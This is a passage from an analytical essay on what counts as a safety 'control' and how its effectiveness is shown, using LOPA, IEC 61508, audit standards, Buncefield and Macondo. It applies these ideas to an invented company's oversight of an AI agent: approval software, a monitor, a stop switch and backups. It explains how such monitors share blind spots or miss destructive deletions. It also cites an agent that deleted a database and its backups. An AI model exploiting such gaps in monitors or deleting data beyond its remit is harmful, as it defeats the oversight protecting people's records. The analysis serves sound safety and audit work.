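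| The alarm shares the faulty gauge | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Neither control works | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

The tank has two controls in every row, but the expected number of overfills in the last row is a thousand times that in the first.

The alarm in the middle row reads the same gauge that controls when the filling system stops. If the gauge sticks at a low reading, the system keeps pumping, which starts the overfill, and the alarm stays silent. Even if the siren passes every test and an excellent operator is beside it, the alarm's chance of failure in this situation is 1, so including it in the multiplication doesn't change the result.

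If the trip reads that gauge too, the result is 0.1, even though neither the alarm nor the trip has broken. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from the British safety regulator HSE, quotes a rule against this from the standard BS EN 61511. Designers may not share a device between the ordinary control system and the safety system if its failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

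Primatech notes that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. Suppose a stuck gauge causes half of the potential overfills, and an operator who enters the wrong quantity causes the rest. The alarm depends on the gauge, so it is useless against the first cause but works normally against the second. The trip has its own sensor and works against both. The gauge contributes 0.05 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0005 overfills a year, and the operator's mistakes contribute 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005. The total is 0.00055, which would narrowly miss a target of 0.0005. Giving the alarm its own sensor would reduce the total to 0.0001 without changing the list of controls.

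The company should ask the same question about its own measures. If the approval software and the monitor share a list of dangerous commands that omits merges, both will let a bad merge through. Multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance of this, because it treats the two failures as independent when they have the same cause.

A control that gets no credit hasn't necessarily failed. Suppose the trip and alarm both work well, but the site has lost its test records. A strict analyst credits neither and gets 0.1 overfills a year, the same as in the bottom row, though the true rate may be 0.0001. Her result means that the site can't support a lower figure, so it would be a mistake to tell the neighbors that the tank will overflow within ten years.

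### Strict rules in practice

Busy people have to apply LOPA's conditions correctly, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) collected LOPA studies from fuel storage sites after the Buncefield explosion of 2005, which followed the overfilling of a petrol tank. It passed 15 of them to its laboratory, where Chambers and colleagues reviewed seven in detail.

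Most of these studies used some data that the reviewers considered inappropriate or very uncertain. Some handled dependencies between the starting event and the protection inconsistently, which is the mistake with the shared gauge. Others broke a starting event into several errors and multiplied their probabilities as if the errors were unrelated. If one tired operator makes two checks and misses each of them one time in ten, the chance of missing both may be much closer to one in ten than to one in a hundred. Only one study tested how much its answer depended on an assumption, and only for a single variable.

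The reviewers knew the sites only from paperwork, so some apparent errors may have had good explanations. The weak calculations also didn't necessarily lead to weak protection. Consultants did most of the studies and generally recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, which the reviewers considered a good position given the problems.

The requirement that a layer be auditable seems to get the least attention. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014), analysts normally confirm effectiveness and independence by the end of a LOPA, but often nobody considers auditability until someone has to do an audit. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* draws on more than 15 years of experience with the method and reports that analysts, operators and installers are often confused about the required attributes. A strict definition can therefore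 produce a list in which every item appears to meet the definition but some do not. That may be worse than an openly loose list, since readers are less likely to question the strict one.

### The case for a strict definition

The best reason to be strict is that most people assume a "control" works. A customer who hears that the company has seven controls on its agent will probably think seven things protect her data. She can't see which of them anyone has tested, or that the monitor and the stop switch serve the same purpose. She would be less likely to be misled if the company used the word only for measures it had evidence for.

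A defender of the loose definition can reply that changing the definition doesn't make anyone run a test. ICMM kept a definition based on intention but required an owner, a performance standard and regular verification for each critical control. The invented company could similarly add columns to its list for the date and result of each control's last test. This reply is convincing for the staff and auditors who see those columns, but it doesn't help the customer, who is told only that there are seven controls.

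I don't think the need for focus gives much support to a stricter definition of "control". A mine manager with two hundred controls to verify is likely to verify many of them badly, and a stricter definition would shorten the list. But ICMM already deals with this by selecting the few controls that are critical, and the others can stay on the list with less frequent checks.

CCPS's history suggests that agreed conditions can also replace a contest of personalities. The HSE review shows that people then argue about data and dependencies instead. This is still progress, because two engineers who disagree about whether an alarm shares a gauge with the filling system can trace the wiring to find out.

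### The case for a loose definition

People need to discuss controls before there can be any evidence that they work. For example, the company might consider making its approval software hold every merge of accounts with different addresses. Engineers will need to compare this control with others, estimate its cost and decide who would run it before they have test results. The strict side has a good answer, which is to use two terms. LOPA's users already distinguish safeguards from independent protection layers, and the company could call an untested measure a "proposed control". Once both sides accept two categories, much of their disagreement is about which one to call simply a "control".

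The strict definition has a harder problem, which is that evidence goes out of date. Suppose the evidence auditor accepts backups as a control only if staff have restored data from them in the past 90 days. On day 91 the backups stop being a control, although nothing about them has changed. If the agent deletes the records that afternoon and the staff restore them all, the auditor will have to say that no control limited the loss.

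He might compare the backups to a driver whose license expired at midnight. She drives as well as she did the day before, but the police still have good reason to keep her off the road. The comparison is useful for deciding what a company may rely on or advertise, but less useful to an investigator who wants to know what saved the records, because the backups did save them.

A strict definition may also favor whatever is easiest to measure. Joy describes a mine supervisor who inspects "telltales", devices in the roof of a tunnel that show whether the rock is moving. This inspection may be crucial, but Joy notes that human acts are usually hard to verify by observation. Similarly, an experienced employee who notices that a merge looks odd could be the company's best protection and also the hardest to document. If only documented controls count, managers may spend money on a less useful device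 because it produces a monthly report.

Defenders of the strict view reply that people are most likely to overrate protection they haven't measured, and that overrating it is worse than underrating it. An analyst who credits a useless alarm will underestimate the risk, and someone may die, whereas overestimating the risk by ignoring a working alarm may lead the site to buy a second trip it didn't need. For a fuel tank, this is a strong reason to demand evidence before giving credit. It is a weaker reason to deny that the alarm is a control, since the analyst can call it one and still enter its chance of failure as 1.

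## Does a control that fails remain a control?

An analyst can give a broken alarm no credit in a risk calculation and still call it a control. Whether that makes sense depends partly on why the alarm doesn't work, because people use "failed control" for at least five different situations. The invented company's human approval of destructive commands could end up in any of them.

1. Never installed. The company announced the approval step, but nobody connected the software to the database.
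2. Incapable by design. The software checks single commands but doesn't look inside saved scripts, so a script full of deletions goes straight through.
3. Disabled or worn out. The software worked until an engineer turned it off to move the database to a new server and forgot to turn it back on.
4. Defeated on one demand. The software holds a deletion, and an employee who has correctly refused dozens of others approves this one by mistake.
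5. Too late. The software sends its hold signal, but the database has already run the command.

A manager who hears only that "the approval control failed" can't tell what to do next. Someone may need to install the approval software, redesign it or change one setting. Or an employee may have approved a deletion by mistake, which may not call for any repair. If employees normally approve one deletion in a hundred by mistake, a single mistake is weak evidence that anything has changed.

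### Failure and fault

"Failed" can describe either an event or a state, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, has a separate term for each. It defines a failure as an event in which an item loses its ability to perform as required, and a fault as a state in which the item can't perform as required because of something internal to it.

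Suppose a boiler's relief valve rusts shut in March and the boiler bursts in June. The valve failed in March and had a fault from then on, which engineers call latent until someone notices it. Most people would say the valve failed in June, and they might waste time looking for what went wrong with it that day.

In the IEC's terms, a control that fails is still the same control, in a worse state, because both definitions assume that the item still exists and that the requirement still applies to it. The rusted valve has a fault only because someone still needs it to open.

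The vocabulary fits some of the five cases better than others. If the company never installed the approval software, no item exists that could have a fault. Software that never looked inside scripts has had a fault since its first day, but it may never have had a failure, because a failure is the loss of an ability and the software never had this one. The IEC allows for faults without an earlier failure by tracing some faults to mistakes in specification, design or manufacture. Whether lateness is a fault depends on what the company required. If it required a hold within ten milliseconds and the software takes fifty, the software has a fault. If nobody wrote down a time limit, the software may be performing as required even as the records disappear.

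*Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on a major oil well blowout, defines safety critical elements as controls or tasks whose failure could cause or contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. This definition also assumes that a failed control is still a control, because its first half would make little sense otherwise.

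### Where a broken thing gets its function

None of this explains why a rusted valve should still have the function of releasing steam when it can't release any. Philosophers have debated this question mostly in biology, where a diseased heart raises the same problem and there is no designer to say what the heart is for.

Larry Wright proposed in 1976, in a passage Godfrey-Smith quotes, that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. A relief valve is on the boiler because it releases steam. Its hissing is only a side effect, because nobody put it there to hiss. A rusted valve that doesn't release steam fits this definition only if the "it" in "it does Z" refers to the kind of valve, so that this one is on the boiler because valves of its kind release steam.

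Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines a thing's function by its history. A thing can have what she calls a proper function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist partly because they did. A heart exists partly because ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is its function even if it is too diseased to pump. Or something with its own function may have produced the thing as a means of performing that function. Millikan calls the product's function "derived". She points out that the producer sometimes works under bad conditions, so the product may never be able to do its job.

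In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins argues that a part's function is a capacity that helps to explain what the whole system can do, whatever the part's history. He complains that philosophers had assumed, without systematically defending it, that naming a function is meant to explain why the thing is there. On his account, a heart functions as a pump because its ability to pump helps to explain how the body circulates blood. In a line that Millikan quotes, he says that anything that functions as a pump "must be capable of pumping", though it doesn't have to be pumping at the time. A good relief valve on a cold boiler therefore has its function, but one that has rusted shut doesn't.

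The two accounts disagree most sharply about a device that never could have worked. Suppose a programmer writes a one-off monitor for the company but gets a comparison backward, so the monitor alerts staff to harmless commands and ignores deletions. Cummins's account denies that it has the function of detecting deletions. Wright's formula seems to deny this too, because the company installed the monitor on the false belief that it detects deletions, and no earlier monitor of its kind did. Millikan's second route gives it the function, because the programmer intended to make something that detects deletions, and on Millikan's account intentions have their own functions, which their products can inherit.

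A simpler test for manufactured things, which Garson considers perfectly clear, is that an artifact malfunctions when it can't do what its maker made it for. This test gives the same answer for the backward monitor and is probably what most engineers have in mind.

But a function that comes from intention is very easy to acquire. If a superstitious manager nails a horseshoe over the server to prevent deletions, the horseshoe has that function too, on either Garson's test or, apparently, Millikan's second route. The historical account explains how something can have a function and fail to perform it, but having the function is no reason to expect that it will succeed.

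Cummins's account has the opposite difficulty, because it includes protection that nobody intended. A database might be so slow that someone notices a mass deletion before it finishes. Sklet's definition excludes this database, but on Cummins's account it has a protective function because the delay helps explain why the records survive. Millikan gives the similar example of a cloud, which functions as a rain producer in the water cycle but has no purpose. The slow database likewise protects the records without having that purpose. The backward monitor does have it, even though it fails to protect them.

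The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Millikan distinguishes having a function from functioning as something, and she calls Cummins's sense of "function" different but equally legitimate (Millikan, 2021). In those terms, the rusted valve has the function of releasing steam but doesn't function as a steam release. "Control" seems to work mostly like her example of "can opener". A can opener too defective to open a can is still a can opener because opening cans is its function.

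Millikan's definition gives the function auditor a respectable theory, but a regulator need not adopt the auditor's usage, because Millikan says the definition is a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of how people use the word.

### The auditors' answer

Financial auditors have to classify broken controls every year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), an auditor who finds that a company's controls can't prevent or detect errors in its accounts on a timely basis reports one of two kinds of deficiency.

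A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when an existing one would fail to meet its objective even if it operated as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a properly designed control doesn't operate as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. If the company's approval software ignores scripts, its design is deficient. If the software is properly designed and running, but the employee who approves commands doesn't understand them, the deficiency is in operation.

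A control with either kind of deficiency is still a control. A missing control is classed as badly designed, even though it has no design of its own, because the deficiency is in the design of the company's whole system of controls.

The five cases then come out as follows:

| Case | Does it have the function, for Millikan? | Does it have the function now, for Cummins? | PCAOB's category |
|---|---|---|---|
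| Never installed | There is nothing to have one | There is nothing to have one | Deficiency in design |
| Incapable by design | Yes | No | Deficiency in design |
| Disabled or worn out | Yes | No, until someone restores it | Deficiency in operation |
| Defeated on one demand | Yes | Yes, if it still has the capacity | Possibly no deficiency |
| Too late | Yes | Only for slower demands | Design, if it is too slow even when it works as designed; otherwise operation |

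The PCAOB treats the fourth case leniently because internal control can't give absolute assurance. An auditor can consider an individual control effective even if it has some deviations. An auditor who found one mistaken approval would reconsider the risk and perhaps look at more approvals, but wouldn't conclude from that mistake alone that the control was ineffective.

In an audit, the severity of a control deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and on how large the error could be, not on whether an error has occurred. If the approval software is off for a month and the agent happens not to delete anything, the deficiency is as serious as if the agent had caused a disaster. The auditor also considers how deficiencies interact, since several small ones affecting the same account can add up to a serious one.

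O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* reproduces a parallel American standard that defines deficiencies in nearly the same words but refers to controls that prevent, or "detect and correct", errors. The requirement to correct errors would matter for the company's monitor, because an alert about a deletion that nobody can reverse would detect the error without correcting it.

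### Buncefield

On December 11, 2005, a cloud of petrol vapor exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, explains in *Buncefield* what went wrong with the depot's controls.

Tank 912 had two means of preventing an overfill. One was a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off three alarms as the level rose. The other was an independent high-level switch near the top, which was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, so none of the gauge's three alarms sounded. The switch also failed to work, and at 5:37 petrol began to pour from vents in the roof.

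The switch was nearly new, and contractors had tested it periodically. Raising its test lever triggered the alarm circuit as if the tank were full, and the tester then had to return the lever to horizontal. The lever could also go below horizontal, which was useful on tanks where the same model detected low levels. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and they didn't fit it. After each test they left the lever in the disabling position or free to fall into it.

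The switch was therefore installed and able to work while the lever was horizontal, but it was disabled when it was needed. On Millikan's account, it had the function of stopping the flow throughout the night, while on Cummins's account it lost that function whenever the lever dropped. The test made things worse because it showed that the alarm circuit worked and then left the switch unable to trigger it. According to a bulletin from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said it did not.

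The PCAOB's two categories don't fit this switch perfectly. The switch would have worked with its padlock, so it doesn't meet the definition of a deficiency in design. But a deficiency in operation requires a "properly designed" control, and the regulators call the lever's extra position dangerous and unnecessary. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping. An auditor could reasonably report the missing padlock as a deficiency in operation and the lack of a procedure for checking the lever after a test as a separate deficiency in design.

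The depot's control room screen also displayed a red "stop" button for closing the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. The button is hard to classify because the site had installed it without the shutdown function it was meant to trigger. In Sklet's terms, it was one element of an incomplete barrier system.

The walls meant to contain spilled fuel were incapable by design. Several had joints without the metal strips that keep such joints watertight in a fire, and the sealant burned away. The gauge is closest to the fourth case, since it usually worked, but it had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. At some point, a control with repeated isolated defeats counts as worn out. Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault.

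Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which was too late. The alarm also started the pump that supplied water for firefighting, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapor.

Official accounts seem to differ on whether Buncefield had one further measure, an alarm for when a tank's level didn't match the filling data. The COMAH Competent Authority reported that later versions of the gauge system could raise one, and implied that Buncefield's could not. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a function already installed there that compared a tank's intended movement with its actual movement and could raise an alarm if they differed. Staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912. These may be different features, but if they are the same one, an investigator who relied on the Competent Authority's account would recommend buying an alarm that the site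 already had.

### Macondo

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing 11 people. Internal standards at BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, called for two barriers against such a flow during various phases of the work. The crew had misread a pressure test and thought the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They also had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed. The preventer was open, but company practice counted an open preventer as a barrier on the assumption that someone or something could close it.

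Every part of the preventer that mattered that night was in place. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's reconstruction shows how little that settled:

| Part | Was it capable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Upper annular preventer, a rubber ring that closes around the drillpipe | Yes, if the flow wasn't too strong | The crew closed it at about 9:43 p.m., but it leaked, probably because the flow eroded the rubber |
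| Pipe rams, which also seal around the pipe | Yes | The crew closed at least one at about 9:47, and it sealed the well |
| Emergency disconnect, which a crew member starts by pressing a button | Yes, while its connections to the rig were intact | Someone pressed the button a few minutes after the first explosion, with no sign of any effect |
| Automatic "deadman" system, which operates the blades if the rig loses contact | Doubtful | It probably operated |
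| Blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and seal the well | For centered pipe, in some conditions | It probably closed on off-center pipe and failed to seal the well |

The pipe rams are the clearest example of a control that worked too late. They stopped the flow from below, but gas had already passed them, and the rig exploded about two minutes later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) says the crew closed the preventer, but oil and gas already above it continued to gush onto the rig. The rams might still have passed a test against their specification the next day.

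The deadman system had two control pods, blue and yellow, and either one should have been enough. The blue pod had failed before the accident because faulty wiring had drained a battery it needed. The yellow pod had a valve with two electric coils, each able to open it alone, but the valve was miswired so that the coils would oppose each other and keep it shut if both had power. One coil's battery was probably flat too, so the other coil could open the valve, and the system sent its command.

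If this is right, a second fault offset the first, and fully charging the yellow pod's batteries beforehand would probably have stopped the pod from working. Counting two pods as two chances of success was badly wrong. The PCAOB allows auditors to skip testing redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective. Redundancy was an objective on the rig, so an auditor following that rule would have needed to test both pods.

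The command went to the blind shear ram, which the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares to a massive pair of metal scissors. The pipe had buckled and was partly outside the blades, so they punctured it without cutting all the way through, and the well began to flow again. The board's investigators think the pipe most likely buckled because of the pressure difference created when the pipe ram closed. If so, the first control worked but caused the second to fail, and that failure undid what the first had achieved.

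Whether the shear ram was "defeated on one demand" or "incapable by design" depends on how one defines its function. Its manufacturer designed it to cut centered pipe, and missing off-center pipe doesn't count as a failure of that function. But the people on the rig needed it to seal the well in an emergency, when pipe may be anywhere, and the design was inadequate for that. The investigators also calculated that, in the likely conditions at Macondo, the ram couldn't have cut even centered pipe if the annular preventer had sealed properly, because the ram would have had to close against higher pressure.

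For most of the drilling the crew had used a thicker pipe, and the ram's record with that pipe shows how much a judgment of capability can change. In 2001 the preventer's manual listed the ram as able to cut the pipe, and in June 2003 it did. In 2007 the manufacturer published a new method of calculation, under which the ram was not capable of cutting it. Given all three facts, the ram might cut the pipe, but nobody should have relied on it to do so. At least one of the rig's senior supervisors knew about the limit. Transocean had a workaround in which a stronger set of blades cut the pipe first, but the deadman system wasn't programmed to use it.

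Transocean deliberately installed the lowest of the preventer's three pipe rams upside down to hold pressure from above during tests, which made it useless against a blowout. It seems better to say that Transocean gave the ram a new function than to call it a malfunctioning barrier. Under Garson's test it would count as malfunctioning, because its maker built it to stop flow from below. If its function had changed, anyone counting barriers should have counted only two pipe rams.

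Some of this reconstruction is uncertain. Other investigators reached different conclusions about the deadman system, most of them before the full test results were available. The shear ram may have closed only on April 22, when responders triggered it with underwater robots. If so, the deadman system belongs among the disabled controls. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers its own version the most likely but says it can't rule out all the others.

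### Should a dead switch stay on the list?

The best reason to keep calling the Buncefield switch a control is that doing so directs attention to the switch. Investigators asked why it did nothing, and they traced the failure to its lever, then to the padlock, and then to the supplier, who hadn't explained the padlock. A court convicted both the supplier and the installer of safety offenses. If the investigators had reported only that Tank 912 had no working high-level protection, the obvious remedy would have been to install some. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. If the same contractor had installed the same model in the same way, the second switch could have failed too.

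Not calling a failed control a control would prevent a different mistake, which also happened at Buncefield. The site relied more on the switch as the gauge became less reliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Each looked acceptable because the other was there. The site's auditors didn't catch this. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the auditors had checked whether systems were in place, but not whether they were used or effective. At Macondo, the crew had a written requirement for two barriers, but the cement had failed and the blowout preventer had hidden faults.

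The evidence auditor's refusal to count a dead switch as a control may well not have helped at Buncefield. For most of the time nobody there knew that the switch was dead, and it had passed its tests, so he could well have counted it. People can refuse to call a dead device a control only after they find out that it is dead, and by then it would be more useful to repair it.

His rule would have had more effect when people knew a control had failed. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, yet the tank stayed in use until contractors fitted the new one on July 1. Tank 911, which was very busy, had operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months. If the site had required two working controls to fill a tank, and hadn't counted a failed switch as one of them, someone would have had to stop the filling or sign for an exception.

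But that rule relies on the word "working", so it would be just as effective if everyone still called the dead switch a control. The function auditor can keep the switch on her list, marked "out of service since April", provided that someone keeps such notes up to date.

The case for using the word "control" is weaker when nothing was ever installed. The disconnected "stop" button at Buncefield was worse than no button, because a supervisor in an emergency might have lost seconds pressing it. An investigator can describe it as a missing shutdown with a misleading picture on the screen, which conveys everything "failed control" would and makes the necessary repair clear.

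When a control is out of service, the more urgent matter is what people do until it works again. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends that the written performance requirements for a safety critical element include measures to compensate when it is out of service. For Tank 912, those measures could have been checking the level by hand during every delivery or leaving the tank out of use until July.

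## How can a control's effectiveness be demonstrated?

To demonstrate that a control works, a company first has to decide what to measure. An "effective" box on an audit form covers several properties, and a control can have some of them without the others. Sklet recommends describing a barrier by five attributes, which the invented company could apply to its backups:

| Attribute | Meaning | What to check for the backups |
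|---|---|---|
| Functionality | How well the barrier performs its function under stated conditions | Whether a restore brings back every customer and order |
| Reliability | The chance that it performs on demand | How often a restore succeeds |
| Response time | The time from the start of the problem until the barrier has done its job | How many hours pass before staff can use the records again |
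| Robustness | The ability to withstand the accident and keep working during it | Whether the deletion could destroy the backups too |
| Triggering event or condition | What sets the barrier off | Whether someone notices the loss before the old copies expire |

Sklet also calls functionality "effectiveness", but it is narrower than the reduction in harm that the word usually suggests. An emergency valve on an oil platform that closes every time but leaks a little internally is perfectly reliable but not fully functional. Gas detectors that always respond to gas can have the same problem if they are mounted where gas rarely goes.

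Response time also depends on how engineers word the function. For a system that drenches a fire with water, Sklet measures the time until the specified amount of water arrives, so the system could meet its time limit even if it doesn't put out the fire.

One successful test restore is some evidence of a backup's functionality and reliability but not of its robustness, though most managers would probably accept it as sufficient. PocketOS's agent deleted a database and its backups with a single call, and a test restore could have succeeded the day before.

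Hauge and Øien's (2016) *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* advises companies to write performance requirements for each part of a barrier during design and verify them throughout operation. It recommends a status panel for daily decisions, other tools for problems that develop gradually, and reviews that cover years. For the backups, a requirement might be "restore all customers and orders within four hours, from a copy that the agent can't reach", and an auditor can test each part of it separately.

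### Putting a number on reliability

Engineers usually express reliability as a probability of failure on demand, or PFD. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508, which covers safety functions performed by electrical and electronic systems, including their software. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* explains that the standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for the highest risks. A SIL 1 function has an average PFD between 0.01 and 0.1. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function must fail, on average, on fewer than one demand in 10,000. For functions that run continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

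A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, which usually includes a sensor, a logic unit that triggers the response and a device that carries it out. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* shows that if the three parts are independent and reliable, their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) approximately add up. Suppose a fuel tank's level sensor has a PFD of 0.004, the logic unit 0.0005 and the shutoff valve 0.006. Each part is good enough for SIL 2 or better, but the total is 0.0105, so the function only reaches SIL 1.

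The company's monitor and stop switch also depend on staff to act on the monitor's alerts. If the monitor misses 5% of bad deletions, staff miss 20% of its alerts and the switch fails 1% of the time, the combination fails to stop about a quarter of bad deletions. A better switch would barely lower that rate, because most of the failures come from missed alerts.

These numbers suit hardware better than software because hardware wears out at somewhat predictable rates. Software fails because of design mistakes, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that IEC 61508 has no explicit numerical reliability requirements for software. The standard treats software failures as systematic rather than random.

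The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027. Voting on the final proof closed on November 13, 2026. IEC (2026) lists among the main changes a clearer distinction between the safety integrity level (SIL) that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a design has achieved.

### Proof tests

A proof test is a regular check for hidden failures. Staff might, for example, raise the fuel level to see whether the alarm sounds.

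Suppose a component develops hidden failures at a constant rate of *r* per year, and staff test it every *T* years and immediately repair any failure they find. The chance that the component has failed is zero just after a test and rises almost linearly to about *rT* just before the next one, so the average is about *rT*/2.

If *r* is 0.02 a year, testing the component every year gives an average PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. Testing it every five years gives about 0.05, and near the end of each interval the chance that the component has failed is almost one in ten. The longer interval makes the same component about five times as likely to fail on demand, and a buyer can't learn the maintenance schedule from the manufacturer's certificate.

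Most proof tests find no failure, even when the component isn't especially good. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component with two hidden failures per million hours passes about 56 yearly tests, on average, before it fails one. A site with one such device could go decades without learning much about its failure rate. A site with 25 would expect to find a failure about every two years. Companies therefore have a good reason to pool their test records.

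When a yearly test finds a dead component, the component failed about six months earlier on average, and everyone thought they were protected in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains why it might not. A test would destroy some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Testing others would expose workers to pressure or toxic material, and some kinds of failure cannot be tested for directly.

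Even a small gap in test coverage can greatly increase the average PFD. Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of hidden failures, and the other 20% remain until the site replaces the component after ten years. The first group contributes 0.8 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.008 to the average PFD, and the second contributes 0.2 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.02. The total is 0.028, nearly three times the figure for a perfect test, and most of it comes from failures that the yearly test cannot detect.

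Slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2007) call these "test independent" failures and attribute them to differences between a test and a real demand. At Buncefield, the test itself could leave the high-level switch disabled, which is worse than any failure included in this calculation.

Duplicate components help less than people expect. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. Each averages one hidden failure per million hours, and staff test them yearly. If the sensors fail independently, the average PFD is about 0.00008, in the SIL 4 range. But if 10% of the failures disable all three together, the PFD is about 0.0005, in the SIL 3 range, and these shared failures account for about 87% of it. Adding a fourth sensor of the same type would do little to prevent them.

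Repairs can also interrupt a control's protection. Lundteigen and Rausand compare two ways to carry out a month-long repair on a pair of components, either of which can do the job alone. If staff disconnect both components while they fix one, the repair adds about 0.0015 to the average PFD, while hidden failures add less than 0.00003. If staff stop the dangerous process during the repair, the repair adds nothing to the average PFD.

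None of this transfers directly to software. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes two quantities, both called "probability of failure on demand". One is the average chance that a device is out of action when a demand arrives, which regular tests reduce. The other is the constant chance that a program, starting normally, runs into an error in its own design. If the company's approval software ignores scripts, testing it weekly instead of yearly won't fix that.

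But the settings around the software can decay much as hardware does. Suppose an administrator wrongly widens the agent's database permissions once every five years, so *r* is 0.2. If someone reviews the permissions yearly, the permissions will be wrong about 10% of the time. A monthly review reduces that to less than 1%.

### What a clean test record supports

Software engineers more often test a program on many demands and count the failures. Even if the program never fails in testing, they can calculate how high its failure rate might be.

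Suppose a control fails on a fraction *p* of demands. The chance that it handles one demand correctly is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it handles *n* independent demands correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run this long has a chance of exactly 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

It takes 299 tests without a failure to support a claim that a control's failure rate is at most 1%, and 2,995 to support 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher than claimed, a run of that many tests without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. The number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the claimed failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so supporting a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

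Researchers apply the same formula to AI. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies that a program has learned by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

Ladkin works out roughly how many clean demands would support the limit for each integrity level:

| Level | Average PFD | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
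|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

For a function that runs continuously, demonstrating SIL 4 would take about 300 million hours without failure, or 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard's table of such figures is guidance, not a requirement. The standard recommends statistical testing most strongly for SIL 4 software, where doing enough of it is hardest.

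The method is practical when the required reliability is lower. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear power company that volunteered to test the software of its reactor's main shutdown system. The system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, a modest target because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system without software. The company planned to run 5,000 realistic emergencies on a simulator. If the first 4,603 had produced no failures, that would have been enough for 99% confidence that the system met its target.

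If the software fails partway through the test, the company would have to fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the same test can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes. By their calculation, software that fails on the first demand must handle 6,634 more without failure after the repair. A failure on the 1,000th demand requires 5,635, still about a thousand more than the original test, and a failure on the last requires 2,033. Even these numbers may be too low, because the calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

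Repeating a test until the software passes can make a faulty monitor look effective. A monitor that misses 1% of deletions has about a 5% chance of catching every deletion in a test of 299 independent trials. If the company reran the whole test after every failure and changed nothing, the monitor would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. An auditor who sees a passing report should therefore ask how many other times the test was run.

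A pass also doesn't mean that the control will go the coming year without a miss. With a true miss rate of 1%, the company should expect the monitor to miss one deletion a decade if the agent attempts ten a year, but one every ten days if it attempts ten a day.

### When the formula doesn't apply

The formula assumes that the test demands are independent, that they represent the demands the control will face, and that the system stays the same. Ladkin adds that the testers must detect every failure, including any that another fault hides.

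The company could easily break the first assumption. If an employee logs in as the agent and tries the same forbidden command 299 times, the database will presumably reject it every time. This repeats a single test, so it supports almost no claim about other commands. A dozen different commands, including some inside scripts, would be much better evidence. The formula is not very useful for the permissions, because an engineer can read the list of rights and work out which commands the database will accept.

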